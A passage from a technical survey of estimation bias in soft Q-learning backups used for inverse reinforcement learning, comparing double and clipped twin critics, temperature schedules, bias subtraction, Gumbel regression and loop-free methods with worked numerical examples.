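2. It finds the action a* with the highest value in state s' according to A.
3. It moves A's value for the original state and action towards r + γQ_B(s',a*).

When it picks B, the tables swap roles. Each transition updates only one table, so B's error for a* should be mostly unrelated to the error that gave a* the highest value in A.

The estimate can still be too low, because A sometimes chooses an inferior action and B then estimates that action's lower value. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimator's expected value never exceeds the true maximum, and is below it whenever A has some chance of choosing an inferior action. If all the actions have the same true value, none is inferior and the bias is zero.

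Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and an option to walk away with nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A different learning-rate schedule reduced this to about $9.60. Double Q-learning converged much faster and did not underestimate significantly. Roulette suits it well because almost all the bets have the same average loss.

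### From Double DQN to the clipped minimum

A deep Q-network already has a second set of Q-values in its target network, a delayed copy of the main network that keeps the training target from moving at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) introduced Double DQN, which uses this copy as the second critic. The main network chooses the next action, and the target network evaluates it. This adds no parameters, and it reduced overestimation and produced better policies on Atari games.

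*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that using two estimates removes the positive bias whatever the source of the errors. This requires the two estimates to have independent errors, but Double DQN's second estimate comes from a delayed copy of the main network, which shares most of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only partly reducing the bias.

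The problem is worse in actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy network. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compared critics' estimates with the returns that simulated walking and hopping robots later received. Their version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as a single critic because the policy changed so slowly that the current and delayed networks were nearly the same. Two separately trained critics, each with its own policy, overestimated less.

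They therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning. If a' is the action that the policy takes in the next state, the training target is

r + γ min(Q₁(s',a'), Q₂(s',a'))

To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues train one policy against the first critic and give both critics the same target. The clipped estimate cannot exceed the first critic's. They acknowledge that it may be too low, but consider this far preferable to overestimation, because training makes a policy choose overestimated actions more often and underestimated ones less often.

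### The soft double estimator

For a soft backup, critic A supplies a whole policy, π̂_A, instead of a single action. Critic B evaluates that policy, and the entropy term comes from A:

V_double(s) = Σ_a π̂_A(a) Q̂_B(s,a) + α × entropy of π̂_A

Suppose B's errors have mean zero and are independent of A's. Averaging over them replaces Q̂_B with the true Q. By the definition of the soft policy, Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a), so the average becomes

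V(s) − α Σ_a π̂_A(a) log(π̂_A(a)/π(a)) = V(s) − α KL(π̂_A ‖ π)

Averaging over A's errors as well gives a bias of

−α E[KL(π̂ ‖ π)]

A single critic's bias is +α E[KL(π ‖ π̂)], which has the opposite sign from the double estimator's bias and the two policies in reverse order. The two KL divergences agree to second order in the errors, so when the noise is small, the two biases have nearly the same size and opposite signs.

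In the two-action example with errors of ±1 and α = 1, the single critic's bias is +0.217 and the double estimator's is −0.164. With the same errors at the junction in the commute, the biases are +0.184 and −0.158, respectively.

The actions in the two-action example are tied, so the hard double estimator would be unbiased there. The soft version also gets the average Q-value right, but its entropy term is too low, because noise in A's estimates makes one action more probable when the true policy gives both equal probability. Whenever A's two errors differ, which happens half the time, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.365. This accounts for the whole average shortfall of 0.164.

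At lower temperatures, the entropy term matters less and the two biases are no longer similar in size. At α = 0.1, the single critic overestimates by 0.465, while the double estimator underestimates by only 0.035.

These comparisons assume that all critics are equally accurate, which requires twice as much data for two critics as for one. If A and B instead split a fixed dataset, each has about twice the error variance of a single critic trained on all of it. For small noise, the double estimator's bias is then about −2b, where b is the single critic's bias. Van Hasselt argues that double Q-learning is no less data-efficient than Q-learning because the agent can use both tables when it acts. This helps the agent choose actions, but the backup still relies on tables that were each trained on half the data.

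### Why the minimum overshoots

Taking the smaller of two estimates lowers the result even if there is only one action and no overestimation to correct. The smaller of two independent, zero-mean Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ averages −σ/√π ≈ −0.564σ. If every action has the same σ, clipping lowers all the Q-values in the state by this amount on average, which also lowers the soft value.

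The remaining noise still causes an upward bias. The smaller error has a variance of 0.682σ², so for small noise the clipped bias is about

−0.564σ + 0.682 × (σ²/2α) Σ_a π(a)(1 − π(a))

The downward term is proportional to σ, but the upward bias is proportional to σ². As the critics improve, the overestimation disappears much faster than the correction does. With two tied actions, α = 1 and Gaussian errors, the biases are:

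| σ | Single critic | Double estimator | Clipped twin critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.055 |
| 0.5 | +0.059 | −0.053 | −0.241 |
| 1 | +0.21 | −0.15 | −0.41 |

At σ = 0.1, clipping replaces a negligible error with one about 22 times as large.

A bound shows when clipping is certain to overshoot. Let m(a) be the smaller of the two errors for action a. The clipped soft value equals V(s) + α log Σ_a π(a) exp(m(a)/α). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the bias is at most

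α log E[exp(m/α)] = α log( 2 exp(σ²/2α²) Φ(−σ/(α√2)) )

where Φ here is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is negative whenever σ is below about 1.75α. Below that level, the clipped backup underestimates for any number of actions and any true Q-values, provided the errors are Gaussian with the same σ and the two critics are independent.

With noisier critics, the sign of the clipped bias depends on the number of actions, because a larger set of actions is more likely to include a large positive error. As σ/α grows, the bias approaches −0.10σ for two tied actions, +0.13σ for three and +0.67σ for ten. It stays negative at every noise level for two tied actions, but turns positive at some noise level above 1.75α for three or more. Clipping was designed for the hard maximum, where α is zero and σ/α has no limit. A planner for maximum-entropy IRL with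 a moderate temperature is more likely to be in the range where clipping overcorrects.

### Soft Q Network and soft actor-critic

Liu, Liu and Gu (2020), in *Soft Q Network*, give several soft backups with two critics. The one closest to the analysis above belongs to a variant they call SQN-CF, which takes the smaller estimate for each action before applying the log-sum-exp:

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a))/α)

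In the two-action example with errors of ±1, the smaller of the two critics' errors is −1 three times out of four and averages −0.5. The remaining noise raises the backup by 0.163, so the bias is −0.337.

The basic Soft Q Network computes a soft policy from the first critic, averages each critic's Q-values under that policy, takes the smaller average and adds the policy's entropy. If the delayed copies match the networks they copy, this estimate has a bias of −0.444 in the example. Liu and colleagues also suggest using each critic's largest Q-value instead of its average. This is unsuitable for IRL even with perfect critics, because at the junction it would give −2 + 0.58 = −1.42, while the true soft value is −1.69.

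Soft actor-critic with twin critics draws an action a from its policy network π_φ and estimates the soft value of state s as min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) − α log π_φ(a|s). If π_φ matches the soft policy for the smaller of the two estimates at each action, the average of this quantity equals the SQN-CF value. Any mismatch lowers the average further. In the example, the bias is −0.337 with a perfect match and −0.474 if the policy network follows the first critic alone.

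Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025) note in *IL-SOAR* that several common imitation-learning methods, including the maximum-likelihood IRL of Zeng and colleagues, use soft actor-critic with only one critic. With one critic and a well-fitted policy network, the bias in the example would be +0.217. Two studies that report using soft actor-critic can therefore distort the reward in opposite directions.

### What each backup does to the reward

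In the Left/Right example, all true rewards are 0 and only the values after Right are noisy. The fitted reward for Right is the negative of the bias. The last column shows how often an exact planner would go Right if given that reward. The demonstrator goes Right half the time.

| Backup | Bias | Fitted reward for Right | Exact planner goes Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic | +0.217 | −0.217 | 44.6% |
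| Mean of two critics | +0.114 | −0.114 | 47.1% |
| Double estimator | −0.164 | +0.164 | 54.1% |
| Clipped twin critics | −0.337 | +0.337 | 58.4% |
| Average of single and double estimators | +0.026 | −0.026 | 49.3% |

The double and clipped backups reverse the distortion, so the inferred reward favours states that are rare in the critic's data. Clipping also makes the distortion larger.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that taking the minimum of the two critics has the advantage of favouring states with low-variance value estimates, which should make policy updates safer. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed, so the policy visits undervalued states less often. IRL instead raises the reward in those states to offset the undervaluation. If a better planner later uses the reward, it will not undervalue those states, but the reward will still include the increase.

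The bonus can become large along a path. In the scenic-route example, the driver takes the route 5% of the time, and a single critic has a bias of 0.2 at each of the route's 20 junctions, which corresponds to Gaussian errors with σ ≈ 0.97 at α = 1. With the same errors, the double estimator's bias is about −0.15 per junction and the clipped bias is about −0.41. After discounting, the inferred reward along the route is too high by about 2.7 with the double estimator and 7.3 with clipping. An exact planner would take the scenic route 42% of the time with the double estimator's reward, 99% of the time with the clipped reward, and almost never with the single critic's reward.

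### Averaging and mixing

Averaging two independent critics gives half the error variance of either one, so it roughly halves the bias without changing its sign. Averaging N such critics divides the small-noise bias by N.

Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, combine averaging with a deliberate reduction. Their algorithm keeps N tables and updates a random one after each transition, using the target

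r + γ ( max_a Q_mean(s',a) − √ρ )

where Q_mean is the average of the tables and ρ ≥ 0 sets the size of the reduction. They prove that with ρ = 0 the bias disappears as N grows.

Splitting the same data among more tables does not by itself make their average more accurate. The theorem keeps the number of updates fixed, and each update changes only one table, so as N grows, a typical table has seen almost no data and still holds its starting values. The theorem also measures bias against the tables' own expected values, which can be far from the true Q-values. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter show separately that, with a learning rate N times as large, the algorithm's long-run squared error equals that of ordinary Q-learning.

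The reduction √ρ does little for IRL either. In the tabular case, it lowers b by the same amount in every state, so the differences between states don't change, and only those differences matter when episodes never end or all have the same length. The average bias could be zero while the reward was still too low in rarely visited states and too high in frequently visited ones.

Mixing single and double estimators is more promising, because their biases cancel when the noise is small. Equal weights reduce the bias in the two-action example to +0.026. At lower temperatures the double estimator needs more weight, because its downward bias is smaller than the single critic's upward bias. To remove the bias, the double estimator needs a weight of 57% at α = 1, 69% at α = 0.5 and 93% at α = 0.1.

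Döring and colleagues use a similar mixture with the hard maximum in their method, ADDQ. It estimates the variance of returns for each action and compares it with the average for the state. ADDQ gives the double estimator a weight of 25% when an action's variance is relatively low, 50% when it is about average and 75% when it is high. In their noisy grid world, ADDQ had a much smaller bias than either ordinary or double Q-learning.

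On simulated robots, ADDQ improved on both the single and double critics, but clipping still produced much better policies. That ranking may not hold for inferred rewards, since an underestimate that helps a policy learn still distorts a reward fitted to match behaviour. ADDQ's weights would also need recalculating for IRL, because ADDQ sets them from relative variances within a state, while the weight that cancels the soft bias depends on the size of the errors relative to α.

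### Critics that share their errors

All the figures so far assume that the two critics make independent errors. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that their critics' errors are not independent, because both critics learn from the same stored transitions and from targets that involve each other's estimates. If both critics are trained on the same ten trips through a junction, and traffic happened to be light on all ten, both will overestimate the value of going that way, even if they started with different weights.

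Let c be the correlation between the two critics' errors for the same action. Critic A's policy leans towards the actions that A overestimates. If B overestimates them too, B's evaluation is too high, which adds about 2cb to the double estimator's bias for small noise. The total is

(2c − 1) b

where b is the bias of a single critic. Independent critics give −b and identical critics give +b. At a correlation of one half, the bias is zero to leading order. The double estimator can therefore distort the reward in either direction, and the direction may differ between states if the critics agree more in some than in others.

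Correlation between the two critics' errors weakens clipping gradually. The smaller of two Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ and correlation c averages −0.564σ√(1 − c), so at c = 0.9 the downward shift is still about a third of its size with independent errors. For two tied actions at temperature α = 1 and c = 0.9, the clipped bias is about −0.03 at σ = 0.5 and +0.03 at σ = 1. Both biases are much smaller than with independent critics, but only because the upward and downward shifts happen to nearly cancel.

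An analyst could estimate c by training several pairs of critics on resampled data and comparing their errors across pairs. Comparing the two critics in a single pair is not enough, because it measures only how much they disagree, not the error they share.

### Noise in the acting policy

Adding a second critic to the backup does not remove noise from the learner's policy. If that policy comes from one critic, as in SQN-CF, it still takes rare actions too often on average. In the earlier example with 100 visits to a state, an action that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time therefore gets an inferred reward about 0.18 too low relative to the other action.

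Taking the minimum in the acting policy as well can reverse the bias in the inferred reward. Suppose the rare action has 10 samples and the common one 90, with a standard deviation of 2 per sample and α = 1. The errors then have standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.21, so taking the minimum lowers the rare action's Q-value by 0.36 on average and the common action's by only 0.12. The learner therefore doesn't take the rare action often enough. After allowing for the remaining noise, the rare action's inferred reward is about 0.12 too high instead of 0.18 too low.

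The mean of the two critics is a safer choice for the acting policy because it halves the variance of independent errors and does not penalize an action for having fewer samples.

### Imitation learning with several critics

*IL-SOAR* uses extra critics for the opposite purpose. Viel and colleagues want the learner to explore, so they make it optimistic about actions on which the critics disagree. Their algorithm works with costs instead of rewards, so the optimistic choice is the minimum of several critics, which is equivalent to the maximum when working with rewards.

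They added this to several imitation-learning methods based on soft actor-critic and tested them on four simulated robots with 16 expert trajectories. Average returns improved for every method, and the modified methods matched the originals' best results in about half as many episodes. They also prove that a tabular version can match the expert to any desired accuracy, given enough data. The proof requires 36 log(|S||A|K/δ) critics, where K is the number of iterations and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 iterations and δ = 0.05, that is about 570 critics.

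If a soft backup used the larger of two estimates in the Left/Right example, the bias would be +0.663 and the fitted reward for Right would be −0.663. That is about three times the single critic's error. Overestimation also leads the learner to visit states it has little data on, where new data can shrink the bias, so the final reward could be better or worse than a single critic's. The published comparison doesn't show which, because it measures the returns of the learned policies rather than the quality of the reward.

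Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, use clipped twin critics to stabilize training. They trained a simulated two-legged walker on 100 expert trajectories and compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a standard method that trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Their learner reached expert-level returns of about 300 within 200,000 steps, while GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return.

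The experiment does not isolate the effect of the second critic, because the new method also differs from GAIL in reusing old data, limiting its actions to the valid range and dropping the separate classifier. The method also builds fixed values into the critic's target, 0 for the expert's actions and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for the learner's, instead of learning a separate reward.

A learner could earn high returns in either study even if its fitted reward were distorted. In the Left/Right example, the learner with clipped critics goes Right half the time, as the demonstrator does, so it would score perfectly on a test of its behaviour. Its fitted reward for Right is nevertheless 0.337 too high.

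## Corrections other than a second critic

Adding a second critic usually reverses the bias in the inferred reward or leaves part of it in place. Other methods change the temperature of the backup, subtract an estimate of the bias, compute the soft value differently, or avoid the planning loop. Most of them come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the goal is a better policy. In IRL, they should be judged by whether they remove b(s) from the reward or replace it with another error.

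### Temperature schedules

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* proves that if the Q-values are unbiased, some temperature makes the backup unbiased too. The proof, translated here from costs to rewards, uses the log-mean-exp, which is α times the log of the average of exp(Q/α) over actions, where α is the temperature. As the temperature rises, the log-mean-exp approaches the plain average of the Q-values, whose expected value is at most the best true Q-value. As the temperature falls to 0, it approaches the hard maximum, whose expected value is at least the best true Q-value. The expected log-mean-exp changes continuously with temperature, so at some temperature it equals the best true Q-value.

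The proof does not give a value for that temperature. At the junction in the commute, where the Q-values are −2 and −3, it is about 0.39 if the errors are independent and equal to ±1. In the paper's experiments, 1/α grows in proportion to the number of updates, at a rate chosen from short trial runs. A schedule based on the recent Bellman error gave similar results.

Fox (2019), in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, found an exact formula for two actions. Let A be the estimated Q-value of the better action minus that of the other, and suppose A is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The unbiased inverse temperature is

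1/α = 2|μ|/σ²

The formula applies to the Boltzmann-weighted average of the Q-values, not to the log-sum-exp. Fox calls this operator less well motivated but easier to analyse. The weighted average equals the better action's estimate minus A/(1 + exp(A/α)). At the temperature in the formula, the product of this last term and the normal density of A is an odd function of A, so it integrates to zero. The expected weighted average is therefore the better action's true Q-value.

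Fox tested the formula in a small grid world with eight directions of movement, each encoded as three binary choices. The rewards were noisy, and the agent often slipped into a neighbouring cell. Fox kept 20 tables of Q-values and used their mean and variance to set the temperature. The average estimate approached the true values faster with this schedule than with inverse temperatures twice or half as large, or with ordinary Q-learning. In the one state Fox examined closely, the early bias faded as it would if later updates added no bias. However, Fox started all 20 tables at the true optimal values plus noise, which a real algorithm could not do.

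With more than two actions, a numerical search can replace the formula. In each state, it looks for the temperature at which the average log-mean-exp of several critics equals the largest of their averaged Q-values. That target is somewhat too high because it is the maximum of noisy averages. For two tied actions and five independent critics with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the excess is about 0.25σ.

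All of these schedules are designed to estimate the value of the best action, but IRL requires the soft value. At the junction, the best action is worth −2 and the soft value is −1.69. A backup that is unbiased by Fox's standard is therefore 0.31 too low for IRL, a larger error than the single critic's upward bias of 0.184. This error remains even with a perfect critic. In general, the shortfall is −α log π(a*|s), where a* is the best action, and the inferred reward rises by the same amount. The increase is almost zero where one action dominates and α log n where n actions tie, so the inferred reward would be biased towards places with many good options, whether or not the demonstrator cares about having options.

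Using the scheduled temperature for the demonstrator as well would be worse, because the modelled driver's choices would then depend on how much data the analyst had collected. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 at the junction, σ² is 2 and Fox's temperature is 1, the same as the driver's. Doubling the critic's data halves σ² and lowers the temperature to 0.5, so the modelled driver would take the bridge 88% of the time instead of 73%.

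### Separate temperatures for backups and choices

An algorithm could keep α as the temperature for the demonstrator's choices but lower the temperature in the backup until the expected soft value is correct. For fixed Q-values, the soft value rises with temperature at a rate equal to the entropy of the soft policy, so lowering the backup temperature by about b(s) divided by that entropy cancels a small bias. In the two-action example with errors of ±1 and α = 1, a backup temperature of 0.54 gives an average of 0.693, the correct value.

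Lowering the backup temperature below α can remove b(s), unless the expected hard maximum exceeds the true soft value, in which case no temperature works. For two tied actions with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, this happens when σ is above about 1.23α. The right temperature also differs between states and has to return to α as the data improve. If the critic in the two-action example became perfect and the backup temperature stayed at 0.54, the soft value would be 0.32 too low.

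Using different temperatures for the choice probabilities and the backup also breaks the derivation of the likelihood gradient, which cancels the soft value in one against the soft value in the other. The difference between the demonstrator's visits and the learner's is then no longer the exact gradient. The model would also describe a demonstrator who chooses erratically now but plans as if she will be more careful later. Finally, choosing the backup temperature requires an estimate of b(s), which the analyst could instead subtract directly.

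### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

To subtract the bias, an analyst can train several critics, measure how much their Q-values vary in each state, put those variances into the small-noise formula and subtract the result from the soft value. Another option avoids the formula. With K independent, equally accurate critics, let V_mean be the soft value of their averaged Q-values and V_avg the average of their separate soft values. For small noise, V_mean has a bias of b/K and V_avg has a bias of b, so the combination

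(K × V_mean − V_avg) / (K − 1)

has no bias to leading order. Statisticians use the same idea in the jackknife.

The table shows the bias that remains in the two-action example. The middle column assumes the analyst knows the error variances exactly but has to use the noisy soft policy in the formula. The last column uses two critics.

| α | No correction | Small-noise formula subtracted | Combination of two critics |
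|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.217 | +0.039 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 | +0.331 | +0.064 | +0.051 |
| 0.1 | +0.465 | −0.785 | +0.198 |

Both corrections remove most of the bias when the errors are no larger than α. At α = 0.1, the formula overcorrects badly, but the combination still removes more than half of the bias.

Fox warns that subtracting a poor estimate of the bias can make the value estimate worse, although a bias known exactly could be subtracted without harm. Five critics give only a rough estimate, since a variance estimated from five normal draws has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. The harm to a soft backup is limited when the noise is small, because b(s) is then small too. If the true bias is 0.2, an error of 71% adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 to the soft value. At α = 1, that noise creates a new bias of at most about 0.0025 one step earlier, if the choice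 there is between two actions and only one leads to this state.

Errors that the critics share are more serious. If the errors of any two critics have a correlation of c, the combination leaves a fraction c of the bias in place, however many critics there are. The errors of critics trained on the same ten trips through a junction could easily have a correlation of 0.8, and the correction would then remove only a fifth of the bias. Training each critic on a different resample of the trips reveals more of the sampling error, and the analyst can then subtract the estimated bias from the soft value of a critic trained on all the trips. Resampling does not reveal errors caused by the network's limited capacity. It also reveals little about errors on actions nobody has tried, where the networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

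Subtracting b(s) from every backup can also create an error where none existed. When a critic's errors stay fixed during training and the reward is flexible enough, the reward absorbs them and has no systematic penalty. The subtraction then makes the inferred reward too high by γE[b(s')]. In the Left/Right example, it would raise the average reward for Right from its correct value of 0 to +0.217. Before correcting the backup, analysts therefore need to know whether their critic's errors change between reward updates, which they could check by retraining the critic from new starting weights and new samples at a fixed reward.

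### Gumbel regression

Garg and colleagues avoid the integral over continuous actions by fitting the soft value as a regression. For a number x and an estimate h, their loss is

E[ exp((x − h)/α) − (x − h)/α − 1 ]

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = α log E[exp(x/α)]. If x is the Q-value of an action drawn uniformly at random, h is the log-mean-exp, which differs from the soft value only by a constant. If the actions come from the demonstrations instead, frequent actions get more weight and h is no longer the soft value used in IRL.

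The loss is also the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, of a model in which x equals h plus an error with a reversed Gumbel distribution. The method does not remove b(s), although the error term may suggest that it accounts for the critic's noise. When the critic is frozen, the regression recovers the log-mean-exp of the noisy Q-values, so it has the same bias as the ordinary soft backup.

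The bias grows when the critic keeps changing during the regression, because the expectation in h then covers the noise as well as the actions, and an overestimate raises h just as a good action does. In the two-action example, h is too high by log cosh(1) ≈ 0.434, twice the usual bias. The excess is the same if both actions always share the same error, although b(s) is then zero. For normal errors with a common standard deviation σ, the bias is σ²/(2α), which is the upper limit on b(s).

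Random transitions would cause the same problem if the regression used sampled next states directly. Garg and colleagues avoid this by fitting the soft value separately and training the Q-values on it with an ordinary squared error, which averages over next states correctly.

They expected their method to be more robust to overestimation and tested it without twin critics. They modified TD3, the algorithm in which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced clipping, and removed the clipping. This version earned higher returns than standard TD3 on all but one of the simulated robot tasks. However, a policy can earn higher returns while its value estimates remain too high. The variant also used the simpler loss for deterministic transitions, so the test provides little evidence about random ones.

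### Bounds on the value

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, limit how wrong a Q-value can be. Take any estimate Q̂ with soft value V̂, and let Δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V̂(s')] − Q̂(s,a) be its Bellman error. They prove that the true Q-value lies between

r(s,a) + γE[V̂(s')] + γ min Δ/(1 − γ)

and the same expression with max Δ in place of min Δ, where the minimum and maximum cover all states and actions. Their algorithm clips each Q-value to this range. With valid bounds, clipping does not change the solution to which exact backups converge.

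The bounds completely remove a uniform error. If every Q-value is too high by 5, then Δ is −5(1 − γ) everywhere, and both bounds equal the true Q-value. But a uniform error is harmless in IRL when episodes never end. The harmful part of the bias varies between states, and the bounds do little to correct it. If Δ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bounds lie 49.5 above and below the soft backup, which is too wide to correct an overestimate of 0.2.

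Exact bounds also require the true transition probabilities, and an algorithm that had those could compute exact backups anyway. Adamczyk and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities from samples in randomly generated mazes. When they kept the tightest bounds found so far, the Q-values collapsed to incorrect values, so they used only the current bounds at each step. The collapse makes sense, because the lowest of many noisy upper bounds is likely to be too low. With neural networks, they take the minimum and maximum of Δ over a batch of data, which can miss the extremes and make the range too narrow. In IRL, the bounds would also need to be recomputed after every reward update.

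Clipping sped up learning in the mazes and could save computation in an inner loop. But it would leave the uneven bias in the reward roughly unchanged, or add a new error if the estimated bounds were too tight.

### Distributional critics

A distributional critic learns the distribution of the return from an action instead of only its mean. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) uses one in an imitation-learning method that computes its reward from the critic. The critic estimates quantiles of the return, but the loss uses only their weighted average, which is an ordinary Q-value.

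The spread of returns is easy to confuse with the critic's error. Suppose a ferry trip costs 0 or 10 with equal chance. The variance of the return is 25 no matter how many trips the critic has seen, but after a million trips the critic's estimate of the mean would be nearly exact. If the choice were between the ferry and an equally good bridge with a known value, an analyst who used 25 as the error variance in the small-noise formula would subtract about 3.1 from a soft value that needed almost no correction. Fox draws the same distinction between randomness in the environment and uncertainty from incomplete learning. If the analyst also knows the number of independent samples, n, the spread can be used to calculate the sampling variance of the mean, which is 25/n.

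The distributional critic in *RIZE* does not correct b(s) by itself. *RIZE* estimates the next soft value from one action drawn from a policy network. For a fixed policy, this estimate is linear in the Q-values, so independent noise averages out. But the policy trains on the smaller of two critics' Q-values, so its errors depend on theirs. The remaining bias could have either sign, as in soft actor-critic.

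Karimi and Ebadzadeh also penalize rewards for straying from two adjustable targets, one for the expert's actions and one for the learner's. With a penalty weight of c, the optimal reward stays within 1/(2c) of the range between the targets, which limits how large an error can become. But they show that if the learner's visits match the expert's exactly, the optimal reward is the same constant everywhere, which cannot explain why an expert prefers some states to others. The penalty therefore stabilizes training but hinders accurate reward recovery.

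With three expert trajectories, the distributional critic outperformed an ordinary Q-network on all four simulated robots, and only the distributional critic reached expert level on the humanoid. The comparison measured returns, so the improvement could come from more stable training rather than less bias.

### Methods without an inner loop

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* fits Q-values by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrated actions while making the soft Bellman equation hold for one anchor action in each state, whose reward is known. It then computes the other rewards from the fitted Q-values instead of running an inner loop. The method doesn't need a model of the transitions.

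The method does remove one error caused by sampling. The squared difference between a Q-value and its target from a single next state has an expected value of

(Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of V(s')

If the anchor action leads to soft values of 0 and −2 with equal probability, their variance is 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected squared difference is then 0.81 even if the Q-value is perfect. Minimizing it would favor estimates that put the two soft values too close together. The empirical-risk method trains a second function to predict the average next soft value, uses it to estimate the variance, and subtracts that from the loss.

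This correction does not cover noise in the Q-values, so the next soft value is still too high on average, and the anchor action carries the overestimate back from state to state. Let B(s) be the average error in the soft value of s. Apart from errors in the estimated odds between the two actions, the reward read out for an action is wrong by

γ( E[B(s')] after the anchor action − E[B(s')] after this action )

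An action's inferred reward is therefore too low if the action leads to states with more inflated values than the anchor does, and too high if it leads to states with less inflated values.

In the scenic route example, suppose the anchor is the direct road at home and one of the two exits at each of the 20 junctions. With ten observations per junction, estimating the anchor's probability by counting adds about 0.06 to each soft value. At γ = 0.99, the first junction's soft value is then too high by 0.06 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.1. The estimated rewards along the route are right on average, because both exits from a junction lead to the same place. But the estimated reward for turning onto the route is about 1.1 too low, so an analyst would conclude that the driver dislikes the turn itself.

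The paper proves that its estimate converges to the true Q-function, with a statistical error that falls as 1/N for N samples. It measures success by the squared reward error averaged over the demonstrator's visits, so a state with 0.1% of those visits could have a reward error of 1 and add only 0.001 to the average. The guarantee is therefore weakest in rarely visited states, where b(s) tends to be largest.

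The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues also reads out a reward, but it learns the Q-values differently. It first trains a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. This model estimates how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes. For a soft policy, that slope equals the slope of the Q-value divided by α, apart from a term for the reference policy. The method then proceeds in these steps:

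1. It trains a Q-network to match the slopes and to rank demonstrated actions above slightly altered ones.
2. It fits the soft value by Gumbel regression.
3. It adds an offset to each state, chosen to keep the implied rewards small and the values of final states at zero, and refits the soft value.
4. It trains a reward network on Q(s,a) − γV(s').

Noise enters through the slopes, not through repeated planning, because no policy optimization takes place. The Q-value error caused by a wrong slope grows with distance from the demonstrated actions, so Q-values are least reliable for the actions farthest from them, which the log-sum-exp also includes. Suppose steering angles range from 0 to 1, all have the same true Q-value, and α = 1. If the estimated Q-values are right at the middle of the range but have a slope of either +4 or −4, the soft value is too high by 0.60.

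Gumbel regression does not remove this bias, so the reward is too low by γ times the overestimate. It does not double the bias either, because the Q-network is frozen during the fit. The offsets in the third step are a form of potential-based shaping, so they can move the error between states but do not eliminate its effect on behaviour. If the soft value at each of the scenic route's 20 junctions is too high by 0.2, the penalties along the route add up to about 3.6, the same as with an inner loop.

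### Debiased estimation

Statisticians have a general way to make an estimate less sensitive to errors in its ingredients, and econometricians apply it to dynamic discrete choice models. Let θ be the quantity of interest, such as the average reward for crossing the bridge, and let η̂ stand for everything estimated along the way, including the policy and the transition probabilities. The debiased estimate is

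θ̂ = θ(η̂) + (1/n) Σ_i φ(o_i; η̂)

where the o_i are observations that played no part in estimating η̂. The influence function φ measures how the observations disagree with η̂ and how much each disagreement matters for θ. For transitions, it compares the values of the next states that actually occurred with the average that the model predicted. The analyst chooses φ so that a small error in η̂ changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts on average. Only squares and products of errors remain.

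For a single soft value, critic A can supply the estimate and an independent, unbiased critic B the correction:

V̂_A(s) + Σ_a π̂_A(a)(Q̂_B(s,a) − Q̂_A(s,a))

The weights are π̂_A because the soft policy is the gradient of the log-sum-exp. By the variational form of the soft value, this expression is exactly the soft double estimator. Its average error is therefore −α KL(π̂_A ‖ π), whatever the errors in A.

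The correction greatly reduces the error when A is consistently wrong. If A always estimates the bridge's Q-value as −1.5 instead of −2, its soft value at the junction is 0.39 too high, and the corrected value is only 0.02 too low. But b(s) is a second-order error because it comes from noise that averages to zero, so a first-order correction does not remove it. In the two-action example, the correction changes the bias from +0.217 to −0.164. Removing the bias requires a second-order correction, such as the combination of critics above.

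The usual guarantee for debiased estimation also requires the errors in η̂ to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that their squares shrink faster than the sampling error, which falls as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 observations, errors of 0.1 in η̂ would leave a bias of about 0.01, as large as typical sampling error. Every relevant action also needs enough data, because when φ corrects an estimated action probability inside a logarithm, it divides by that probability. An action taken 1% of the time therefore gets a weight of 100.

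The method works best for estimating averages over many states, such as the mean cost of tunnels, or a few reward weights. With continuous states, it cannot estimate the reward at each point as accurately. An analyst could therefore get a reliable average from a reward function that is still wrong in rarely visited states.

### Pessimism in offline methods

Debiasing aims for an average error of zero. Many offline methods instead deliberately underestimate values where data are scarce, so that the planner does not choose actions because their values are overestimated. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* describes a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues as a conservative version of an older two-step econometric estimator. The method must first learn a transition model, and the proof that it reaches the best solution covers only linear rewards.

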